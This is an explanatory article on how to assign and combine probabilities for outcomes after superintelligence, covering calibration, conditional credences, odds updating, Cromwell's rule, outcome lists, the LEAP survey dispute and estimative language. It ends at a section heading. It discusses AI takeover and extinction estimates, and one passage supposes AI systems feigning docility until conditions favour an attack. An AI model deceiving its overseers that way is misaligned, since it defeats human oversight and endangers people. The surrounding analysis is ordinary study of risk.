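# Assigning probabilities to outcomes after superintelligence, including the very unlikely ones

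## Credences, calibration and outcomes after superintelligence

Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including fields such as mathematics and law. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. If people build a superintelligent system, it might cure most diseases, give one government lasting control over all the others, kill everyone, or change much less than people expect. Philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers have tried to say how likely each of these outcomes is, usually by giving a probability.

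Such numbers became widely debated in public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger was backing his colleague Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which drew over 110 million views.

### Credence, probability mass and calibration

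A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A credence need not rest on a measured frequency, and for that reason Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to publishing one for extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends using such credences for one-off events.

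The statistician Dennis Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, describes a way to measure a person's credence in a claim. The person chooses between two gambles for the same prize. They win the first if the claim turns out to be true, and the second if a ball drawn at random from an urn is white. The questioner then changes the mix of balls until the person no longer cares which gamble they get. If the urn then holds 5 white balls and 95 black ones, the person's credence is 0.05. A prize would be worthless if humans went extinct, so for that claim the questioner can only ask whether extinction or drawing a white ball seems more likely, which is still easier to answer than "how likely is extinction?"

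Credences also have to be consistent with one another. If exactly one outcome on a list must come true, the credences on that list must add up to 1, and this total is the probability mass to be divided among them. Lindley's example is a geneticist who knows that a plant will be red, pink or white. If the geneticist gives 0.4 to red and 0.2 to pink, then 0.4 is left for white, and the credence that the plant will be red or pink is 0.6, even if the geneticist never considered that question. People easily lose track of the total for outcomes after ASI because they tend to encounter the scenarios one at a time. Someone who reads about four incompatible futures in different books and finds each of them 40% likely has assigned a total of 160%.

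The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* shows what is wrong with this by way of a bet. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. That person should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. The two tickets cost $105 and exactly one of them will pay, so the person loses $5 whatever happens. (People who hate betting may refuse both tickets, and philosophers have argued at length over how much that weakens the argument.)

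Credences can add up to 1 and still be poor. They also need to be calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 200 days, it should rain on about 20 of them. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so a single forecast can hardly be tested for it. If ASI arrives and humanity survives, someone who gave extinction a 10% probability and someone who gave it 0.01% can both say that they expected survival. Scoring rules, formulas that grade a stated probability once the outcome is known, are also limited by the shortage of outcomes.

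### Credence on the supposition of ASI

A conditional credence is the credence a person gives to an outcome, supposing that something else has happened. Lindley gives the example of an engineer who is designing a probe for Venus without knowing how hot the surface is. The engineer works out how well an instrument would perform at each possible temperature, which doesn't require a view on which temperature is the true one. Similarly, a person can ask what would follow from ASI while doubting that anyone will build it soon. The conditional credence is usually written P(outcome | ASI) and read as "the probability of the outcome given ASI".

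To get from the conditional figure to a plain one, multiply by the credence in the condition:

P(outcome and ASI) = P(outcome | ASI) × P(ASI)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of ASI by 2050 and, if it comes by then, a 10% chance that a single government ends up ruling the world for good. The ASI branch contributes 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, or 6%, to the overall probability of permanent world government. If the chance without ASI by 2050 is 1%, that branch adds 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004, or 0.4%, for a total of 6.4%.

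Confusing conditional with unconditional credences can hide disagreements. One person may reach 6% for an outcome from a 60% credence in ASI and a 10% credence in the outcome given ASI, while another reaches it from 10% and 60%. They seem to agree, but once ASI arrives, the first should say 10% and the second 60%. Very small numbers are even harder to interpret. A person who gives one in a million to extinction by AI before 2032 may believe that ASI would be harmless, or only that nobody will have built it by then.

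Hubinger's figure is a plain credence, with a date and no "if". Someone who shared it, gave 60% to ASI within the decade, and thought that no weaker AI could kill everyone would need a credence above 10/60, or about 17%, conditional on ASI within the decade. By contrast, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, made a conditional statement. As Axios quoted it, Christiano expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if it is built "without more robust alignment". That sentence supposes both that ASI is built and that better alignment methods are lacking. Someone could accept it and still have a low plain credence in losing control, because they think one of those suppositions will probably turn out false.

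### Updating by odds

Credences should move when evidence comes in, and the arithmetic is easiest with odds. Odds are the chance for a claim against the chance against it, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1:9. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds. To find it, ask how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and divide by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, then takes a short form:

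new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, gives an example with a die rolled out of sight. A bell has a 20% chance of ringing if the die shows a 1, and a 10% chance otherwise. Before the bell rings, the odds of a 1 are 1:5. When it rings, those odds are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, 20% to 10%, or 2:1, which gives new odds of 2:5. The probability of a 1 rises from about 17% to two in seven, or about 29%.

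Unlike probabilities, the odds of mutually exclusive outcomes can't simply be added. The chance of rolling a number from 1 to 4 on a die is four times one sixth, but multiplying the odds of 1:5 by four gives 4:5, when the correct odds are 2:1. So probabilities are the right form for dividing credence among a list of outcomes, and odds are the right form for revising the credence in one of them.

Odds also make differences between unlikely outcomes easier to see than percentages do. Probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million both look like "basically zero" and differ by less than 0.001, but moving from the lower to the higher requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. The table applies the same evidence, a hundred times more likely if the scenario is true than if it is false, to four different starting points.

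| Starting credence | Starting odds | Odds after the evidence | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1:19 | 100:19 | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1:999 | 100:999 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 1:999,999 | 100:999,999 | 0.01% |
| 0 | 0:1 | 0:1 | 0 |

Before the evidence came in, all four people might have told a friend that they did not believe the scenario. Afterwards, one thinks it probable, one takes it seriously, one can still mostly ignore it, and one has not changed their credence at all.

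### Why a possible outcome should not get zero

The last row is there because zero times any number is zero. Lindley concluded that if a person gives something a probability of 0, no evidence can raise it. The ordinary rules of probability allow this starting point, but Lindley thought it "unreasonably rigid" and proposed an extra requirement that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, each must have a probability above zero. He named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken" (as quoted in Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*).

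Lindley's best-known illustration, which Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes, is the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. A credence of one in a million is enough to let evidence change someone's mind. If astronauts came back with samples of cheese, and such samples were a billion times more likely on a cheese moon than on a rocky one, the odds would go from about one in a million to about 1,000:1 in favour. A starting credence of zero would stay at zero whatever the astronauts brought back. Lindley also points out that two scientists who disagree can look for an experiment that would settle the matter, but no such experiment exists if one of them has ruled out the other's view entirely.

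A person can also assign a probability of zero without writing it down. Lindley imagines a scientist who treats a long sequence of ones and zeros as tosses of a fair coin and gives no credence to any other account. After 100 zeros in a row, the scientist still puts the chance of a one at 1/2. The scientist's probabilities are consistent with each other, and judged by those probabilities the scientist is even calibrated, because the run of zeros is just a freak event. Allowing for a biased coin fixes this case but not a strictly alternating sequence, where the scientist will still say about 1/2 when the next digit is obvious. Each further repair leaves some other pattern excluded. Lindley advises using a simple model as long as it works, with a credence near 1 but short of it, and being ready to drop it. Someone who reasons about ASI only as a tool that carries out its owner's orders makes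 the same mistake as the scientist. They have assigned zero to every outcome in which it does not carry out orders, probably without noticing.

Yudkowsky also advises against assigning probabilities of 0 or 1, and he argues from odds. A probability of 0.9999 is odds of 9,999:1, and 0.99999 is odds of 99,999:1. Each further nine multiplies the odds by about ten, so it takes another piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10. A probability of 1 would mean infinite odds, which no finite amount of evidence can reach. A probability of 0 would also need infinitely strong evidence. Yudkowsky would therefore like a probability theory without 0 or 1. Lindley exempts logical questions from Cromwell's rule, such as the value of the millionth digit of pi, which a long and careful calculation can settle. This exception hardly matters for outcomes after ASI, because few people can prove that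 one of them is contradictory.

Philosophers call the general principle Regularity, and it has a known exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a coin of unknown bias. Suppose someone spreads their credence evenly over every possible bias from 0 to 1. Their credence that the bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is the length of that interval, 0.2. Their credence that it is exactly 0.5 is the length of a single point, which is 0, even though the coin might well be fair. Every way of spreading the credence gives zero to nearly all the possible biases. At most ten can each have a credence of 1/10 or more, at most a thousand can each have 1/1,000 or more, and so on, but a continuous range contains more points than this counting can ever reach. Some philosophers reply that these points should get infinitesimal credences, which are smaller than any ordinary positive number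 but above zero. Others doubt that this works.

Lindley's version for continuous quantities is that the density should never be zero, so that every interval, however short, has positive probability. This allows a person to assign probability zero to the first ASI starting to run at an exact instant, but not to its starting some time in March 2031. A list of what might happen afterwards has a finite number of entries, so this exception doesn't justify giving any of them probability zero.

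### Implausible but not impossible

Suppose someone hears that an ASI might leave Earth within a week of its creation and never come back. They find this silly but admit that they cannot show it is impossible. If they are then asked for a probability, Cromwell's rule is of little help, because it excludes only zero. Someone who says "I don't believe it" could mean one in twenty or one in a million, although the odds differ by a factor of more than 50,000.

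Published estimates vary widely. Scribner (2026) collected several people's p(doom), their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, whereas Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, says 10% to 20% and adds that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

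How implausible an outcome feels is an unreliable guide to its probability, because the feeling depends on which arguments a person happens to have met. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes joining the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute without knowing how worried to be. He writes that, until recently, he had set the risk aside for the reasons that come to mind first, to which people who had studied the subject already had standard replies. Those replies may be wrong, and Gowers takes no firm position. But someone who assigns a low probability because of those first objections may revise it after hearing the replies. Even small changes in the probability matter. Gowers estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

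## Fixing the condition and listing the outcomes

Before assigning probabilities to what might follow ASI, a person has to define ASI and set a date by which it must arrive. They also have to choose a date for judging the outcome and write a partition, a list of outcomes of which exactly one must come true. People who skip these steps often argue about numbers when they have answered different questions.

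### What counts as ASI, and by when

People could disagree about what counts as "clearly" and "nearly all" in the definition "AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines a lower bar, artificial general intelligence (AGI), more exactly. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a top record in past forecasting tournaments). For the panel, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree, before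 2100, that such a system exists.

Someone asking about ASI could keep this structure and replace the 90th-percentile professional with the best one. The limit on cost is easy to forget, but a system that outthinks everyone and costs a million dollars an hour might change little for years, so whoever sets the question has to decide whether it counts. Descriptions of the same condition can also differ. A footnote to the institute's own post describes it as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher standard of performance with no limit on cost.

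The institute asked separately whether AGI will arrive and when. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. A person with exactly those views gives AGI a 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. The deadline can also change what a person expects afterwards. ASI in 2030 would arrive under today's governments and safety methods, but ASI in 2090 might not, so a person can consistently give different values to P(outcome | ASI by 2030) and P(outcome | ASI by 2100).

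Many conditions include more than the arrival of ASI. In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave several estimates of the risk of an AI takeover, which differ largely because they had different conditions and dates. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk" of takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) adds that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and that he hoped governments would slow development down. Days later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers move at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow.

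Christiano's 10% includes the possibility of a slowdown, while his one in three is conditional on no slowdown. The 30% obtained by dividing the first by the second is therefore not his probability of takeover if superintelligence arrives within the year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes Christiano accurately, but someone who reads only the title could take "next year" to mean 2027, when he meant the coming twelve months. "About 10%" is also more precise than what he said, since anything above roughly 3% is more like 10% than like 1% if closeness is measured in ratios.

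### A date for judging the outcome

Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes twelve possible futures, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a sentence or two. In the Descendants scenario, AI systems replace humanity but give it a graceful exit, so that people come to see them as worthy heirs. Whether this counts as human extinction depends on the date chosen, because nearly everyone might be alive ten years after ASI but nobody might be left a century later.

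Judging outcomes at an early date can also hide an important difference between them. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes one world in which AI systems remain useful tools and another in which they kill everyone. In the second, the systems may pretend to be docile until conditions are right for an attack. If they do, anyone classifying outcomes before the attack would put both worlds in the same category.

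The date for judging outcomes can be a calendar year or an interval after ASI. If the date is 2050, an ASI built in 2030 has had twenty years to change the world, while one built in 2049 has had only one year. An interval such as ten years after the first ASI gives both the same amount of time. It also suits conditional credences, because nobody has to judge an outcome if ASI never comes. With either kind of date, no one can ever check claims that use words like "permanent". "A single government rules the world for good" could become "ten years after ASI, a single government rules the world and no rival has a realistic way to remove it".

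### Letting questions generate the list

Starting a list of outcomes from one or two questions with mutually exclusive answers is safer than collecting stories, as people usually do, because stories overlap. Two natural questions about the world after ASI are who holds control and who is alive. The table combines the possible answers as of ten years after the first ASI and gives an example of each combination.

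| Human population | Humans could overrule any AI system acting on Earth | Humans could not |
|---|---|---|
| At least half its size when ASI arrived | People use ASI as a tool, well or badly | An AI system runs society and most people live on |
| Less than half, but above zero | A war kills most people, and the survivors command the AI | An AI system keeps a small human population |
| Zero | Impossible | Everyone is dead, from whatever cause |

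This gives five entries, and every possible world falls into exactly one of them. The examples are illustrations, and each entry covers every story with the same two answers. The cut-off at half the population is arbitrary, but some cut-off is necessary because "most people survive" and "many people die" can both be true.

Strange scenarios help find faults in the wording. Suppose an ASI leaves Earth within a week and never returns. No one could overrule it, so in a table that sorts outcomes by whether "humans could overrule the AI", it would go in the same column as the AI dictatorships. Adding the words "acting on Earth" moves it to the other column, where most people would want it.

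A person can then split the entries further, for instance by asking whether human control is in many hands or few. The parts of each entry have to form a partition of that entry, just as the entries do of the whole. (Finer splits, and a catch-all entry for futures nobody has listed, also affect the numbers people give.)

### Overlaps and gaps

Two entries on a list of outcomes might both come true, or every entry might turn out false. Both possibilities need checking even when the probabilities add up to 100%, as the forum post *Is there something like a pie chart of outcomes from AGI?* illustrates. It gives 30% to human extinction, 30% to "alignment with good outcomes", 20% to alignment with mediocre outcomes at best, and 20% to unaligned AGI with at least some humans alive. Alignment here means that the AI has the goals people wanted it to have. The post divides the last 20% into 12% for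 humans being useful enough to keep, 6% for an AI that "wireheads" people by directly stimulating their sense of pleasure, and 2% for an AI that has suffering as a goal.

The arithmetic is right, but some outcomes on the list overlap and others are missing. If an aligned AI faithfully serves a government in a war that kills everybody, the result counts as both extinction and alignment with a very bad outcome. An unaligned AI might also spare people simply because it cares about them a little. That future belongs under the 20% entry but fits none of its three parts, which already add up to 20%. Someone replying to the post suggested another case, in which an aligned AI later builds a stronger, ruinous unaligned one. This future moves from one entry to another, and the author didn't set a date for judging it.

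Fixing such a list mostly means ordering the questions. The author could first ask whether any humans are alive ten years after AGI, and ask about alignment only if some are. The war then counts only as extinction.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies futures in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. It separates unintended killings from intended ones, then divides the intended ones by whether the intention lay with states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself. Every killing must fall under at least one of these five headings. Several can fit at once, so Critch and Tsimerman assign each scenario to the earliest heading that fits.

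This rule makes the list a partition, but it narrows what the later headings mean. Suppose someone thinks that an AI system would intend to kill in 40% of such futures, and that in half of those a state would intend it too. The shared cases go under the state heading, which comes earlier, so the AI heading gets 20%. Quoting that 20% as the chance that an AI intended to kill would halve the person's actual estimate. Reversing the order would give the AI heading 40%, though the person's beliefs would be the same.

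Some deaths are still hard to classify as intentional or unintentional. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional killing, machines cover farmland with solar panels and most people starve, but machines also kill human protesters "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman count a killing as intentional if an intention to kill only some people leads to the death of almost everyone. Their story counts as unintentional because most people died from starvation rather than the attack on the protesters. Careful readers could easily disagree about a case where the causes of death were harder to separate.

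The list is also deliberately narrow. It leaves out extinction through falling birth rates and every future in which humanity survives. Anyone using it has to place it under the extinction entry of a broader list.

### What the broader lists divide on

Aaronson and Barak took their idea from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible worlds for computational complexity theory. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures that exclude each other, so only one can be real. Aaronson and Barak make clear that their own five worlds do not exclude each other, and they allow for mixtures and for moves from one world to another. In AI-Fizzle, AI progress stalls. Futurama and AI-Dystopia both have an upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution, mostly for the better in Futurama and mostly for the worse in AI-Dystopia. In Singularia, self-improving AI systems act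 like benevolent gods toward people, and in Paperclipalypse they wipe people out. Aaronson and Barak do not claim to cover every future, and they give no probabilities.

A reader who adds probabilities anyway runs into trouble with the condition. Given ASI, AI-Fizzle is out. Futurama is doubtful, because its AI systems outdo people only in some fields, and AI-Dystopia rests on much the same technical assumptions. That leaves Singularia and Paperclipalypse, a choice between paradise and extinction. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* objects to exactly this picture. Its author expects a future more like the present, a compromise between many parties, in which AI advances gradually and people can trade with AI systems. Someone who shares that view has nowhere to put most of their probability mass if the list has only two entries. (Part of the objection is really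 about the condition, since the author also expects AI that is superhuman at mathematics and science but not at everything else.)

Dividing futures into good and bad also causes a problem because people disagree about which are which. Aaronson and Barak note that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same one AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked what had happened to the world in which everyone becomes a cyborg, Aaronson replied that it probably belonged under Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers life as a cyborg heaven, hell or neither. One person can still use such a list privately. But if two people use it, their probabilities may differ because of their tastes rather than their expectations, and they may later disagree about which outcome occurred.

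Tegmark's twelve scenarios offer far more choice, but in three of them nobody ever builds superintelligence, because a surveillance state bans the research, society gives up modern technology, or humanity destroys itself by other means. Anyone estimating probabilities given ASI should first remove these three. Most of the other nine differ in who is in charge. In Enslaved God, humans confine the AI; in Benevolent Dictator, everybody knows an AI rules; and in Protector God, the AI hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

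The scenarios also differ in ways that don't depend on that question. In Gatekeeper, a superintelligence interferes only as much as it must to prevent the creation of another one. People could otherwise live under almost any arrangement, including the abolished property and guaranteed income of Egalitarian Utopia, so both scenarios could be true together. In both Conquerors and Descendants, AI replaces humans, but the scenarios differ in how this happens and how people feel about it. None of the nine scenarios covers an ASI that leaves Earth. Conn presents the scenarios as options to think about, and they serve that purpose well, but they would need substantial rewriting before anyone could divide 100% among them.

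A list can also cover every possible future without overlap but sort them by something other than their outcome. The Centre for Future Generations arranges five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Those are features of the route to advanced AI, and one route can lead to several outcomes. LEAP panelists have used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks technologies by the size of their impact. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts in 2026 gave an average probability of 35% that AI will rank with electricity by 2040 (Level 8), 24% that it will rank with agriculture (Level 9) and 11% that it will rank with the rise of humans (Level 10), which leaves 30% for all lower levels. Each future gets one level, so the probabilities sum to 100%, but a cure for all diseases and the end of humanity could both be Level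 10.

### Probabilities for events that overlap

A forecaster can reasonably give probabilities for important events that don't form a partition, as long as nobody adds them up. In 2023, Christiano published his best guesses about AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of such AI being built, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. These events can overlap, so their total of 88% doesn't mean that he left only 12% for everything going tolerably well.

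In fact he left 54%. Christiano broke the 20% down into 11% for deaths caused by a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 11% is therefore already inside the 22%. The 46% contains both of the other figures: it is the 22% for takeover, plus the 9% for most humans dying without one, plus 15% for failures of other kinds, such as a permanent dystopia. Rearranged so that nothing counts twice, his guesses look like this:

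| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most humans live | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die | 9% |
| Neither, but the future is irreversibly damaged | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The table slightly simplifies his beliefs. He set no deadline for takeover, though he said in a reply that nearly all of that probability fell within the ten years. He also admitted that he had treated "most humans die" and "humans go extinct" as about equally likely when adding up the 46%. He told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 33% on one day and 66% on another. The condition mattered much more than these details. The 22% allowed for realistic efforts to prevent takeover. Without any, he would have said about 50%, although he wasn't sure what "no effort" would mean.

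These figures are out of date, but comparing the 22% with Christiano's coin-flip estimate of November 2026 doesn't show how far his views have moved. The later estimate covers the three years after the lecture and assumes development at full speed. It also uses a different definition of takeover. In 2023 he meant that AI systems governed the world without sharing human values or caring much about helping people. In the lecture, as Wells quotes it, he meant that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and that nobody could stop them. Taken literally, the 2026 definition includes a kindly AI ruler, which the 2023 definition excluded. His sense of urgency has certainly grown, and he called the previous three to six months "extremely alarming".

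Takeover and mass death are also easy to confuse. According to the subtitle of Wells's article, AI will "probably" kill most of us. In the remarks Wells quotes, Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if nobody slows down, and calls it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover. Multiplying the two probabilities gives less than 50%. Christiano also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can still be less likely than all the others combined.

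### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

The first wave of LEAP, in the summer of 2025, had problems with both its list of outcomes and its question. Panelists read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load dishwashers, but more slowly than people do. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario falls between the two. Panelists had to predict what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as "best matching" the progress that had occurred.

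The institute first reported the average answers as probabilities, a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the panelists had predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win the election.

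A blogger known as titotal took up the point and worked out how far apart the two can be. Take a panelist who gives rapid progress a probability of 23%. This panelist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if it isn't, because people's judgements vary. The expected share is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

or about 36%. The survey scored answers by their squared error, which rewards giving the expected share, so this panelist should answer 36%. Had it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would have been the median, which is 20%. Neither number is the panelist's actual belief. The gap is even wider in the other direction. If a panelist with the same view of the panel answered 23%, their credence in rapid progress would be only about 4%.

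Nobody knows how many panelists reasoned like this. Some probably just wrote down their own probabilities, and one forecaster on the panel admitted in the discussion to having misunderstood what the answers measured. The results are hard to correct because different panelists may have answered different questions.

Bouchard also objected to the list of scenarios. Panelists could not answer "none of these", and even the slowest scenario described what Bouchard considered AGI or nearly AGI. Offering only scenarios of fast progress might lead people to treat fast progress as the minimum. Bouchard would have made the slowest scenario one in which AI more or less stagnates until 2031.

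One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers futures outside the range described, so the slow scenario would still be the closest of the three if AI stagnated. The author said that a longer list would have tired the respondents and made their answers worse, that other questions in the survey covered the extremes, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that panelists could hardly have seen the slow scenario as a very high bar, because they predicted only a modest share for it. Bouchard answered that people could equally have taken a large share as proof that the panelists had seen past the wording. Only a comparison with a differently worded question could settle the matter.

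The reply about "best matching" is logically correct. Every future has a closest scenario, ties aside, so the three options form a partition. But this changes what the entries mean, as the ordering rule does for extinction scenarios. "Slow" covers everything from complete stagnation to a point somewhere between the slow and moderate descriptions, so a reader who sees only the slow description will misunderstand the number. Bouchard is right that the effect of the wording remains unknown. The claim that the slow scenario was too fast looks weaker, at least for research. In that scenario AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, whereas Constantin mentions hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month of 2026.

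The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism of its reporting and changed the text in December 2025. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The institute had a good reason to ask about the panel's vote, because it can count the votes and score the forecasts even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. It could also have asked panelists, as a separate question, for their own probability of each scenario.

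When the institute asked about AGI in 2026, it did ask for a probability, that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer of 80% is therefore a credence about the panel's agreement, rather than about AGI itself. Someone could answer 80% while being certain that AGI would arrive before 2100, if they gave a 20% chance to the panel never agreeing that it had.

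## Telling a plausibility threshold from an estimate

Most people given a list of outcomes start by crossing off the ones they find implausible, which would probably include an ASI that leaves Earth within a week and never comes back. A person who calls this outcome implausible could mean that they don't believe it will happen, that it isn't worth planning for, or that its probability is below some number, such as one in a thousand. Only the last meaning is about probability, and it gives an upper limit rather than an estimate.

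People can disbelieve in events that have very different probabilities. A commuter might say "I don't believe that will happen" both about the morning train being cancelled and about a meteorite hitting it. The operator cancels perhaps one train in fifty, while a meteorite strike is many millions of times less likely.

Whether an outcome is worth planning for depends on how bad it would be, what preparation would require and whether preparation would help. A one-in-fifty chance of drizzle is not worth planning for, but airlines train pilots for engine failures, which are far rarer. Someone might give the departing ASI a probability of 5% and still not plan for it because they can't think of anything useful to do.

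British officials can leave a risk out of the National Security Risk Assessment for any of five reasons, according to a government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). One is that the reasonable worst case has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next one to two years. The others are that the impact is too small to challenge central government, the risk resembles a more likely one, its description is too specific to assess, or there is too little evidence. So a risk's absence doesn't show that officials thought it improbable. The document also prints the cut-off as 0.00001%, or 1 in 10 million, which makes it unclear whether a one-in-a-million risk would fall below it.

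### Disbelief and the lottery paradox

Some philosophers hold that a person believes a claim if their credence in it is above some threshold, say 0.99. This view is often called the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. With that threshold, believing that the ASI will not leave means assigning a probability of less than 1% to its leaving.

The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961, shows a difficulty with believing every claim whose probability is above a threshold. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. A person's credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, which is above the threshold, so they believe it will lose. They believe the same about every other ticket. If a person who believes several things should also believe that all of them are true together, this person should believe that no ticket will win, even though they know that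 one will.

Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because for any threshold *t* below 1, it returns in a lottery with more than 1/(1 − *t*) tickets. A threshold of 0.9999, for example, fails with 10,001 tickets. Kyburg kept the threshold and gave up the rule about combining beliefs, and others have done the reverse. Either way, someone can reasonably disbelieve each of several hundred strange futures without disbelieving that one of them will happen. To judge how likely that is, they have to add up their credences in each future.

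Isaac Levi, another philosopher, proposed a standard that is separate from probability. For Levi, a claim is a "serious possibility" for a person if it is consistent with everything that person takes for granted. If someone takes for granted that only one ticket can win a lottery, then a win for any given ticket is a serious possibility, whether there are a thousand tickets or a billion, but a win for two tickets is not. The person then divides probability among the serious possibilities only.

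By this standard, denying that the ASI's departure is a serious possibility is a much stronger claim than calling it improbable. It means treating the matter as settled and giving the departure no credence at all, which Lindley warned against, although Levi thought people can have good reasons to stop taking something for granted. The test is still useful for a list of outcomes, because anyone applying it has to name what an outcome conflicts with. An ASI reaching another galaxy by next Tuesday would conflict with the speed of light, but its setting off next Tuesday conflicts with nothing comparable. The departure therefore stays on the list, and its probability still has to be estimated.

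### What "serious possibility" meant at the CIA

Intelligence agencies had trouble with the same vague phrase decades ago. In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to write the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff later asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

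Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20, a sixteenfold difference, though all of them had approved the sentence. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark surveyed how people understood such terms and found general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

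The same kind of confusion affected the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of succeeding at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this thought readers would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

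Kent's remedy was a table that matched phrases to numbers. He and a colleague first tried eleven phrases, but decided the distinctions were too fine for their evidence and settled on five. The lowest, "almost certainly not", meant about 7%, give or take 5 points, though Kent elsewhere explained it as a chance of 5% or less. Below it was only "impossibility", at 0%, so the table had no phrase for a chance of one in a thousand.

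### The bottom of the official scales

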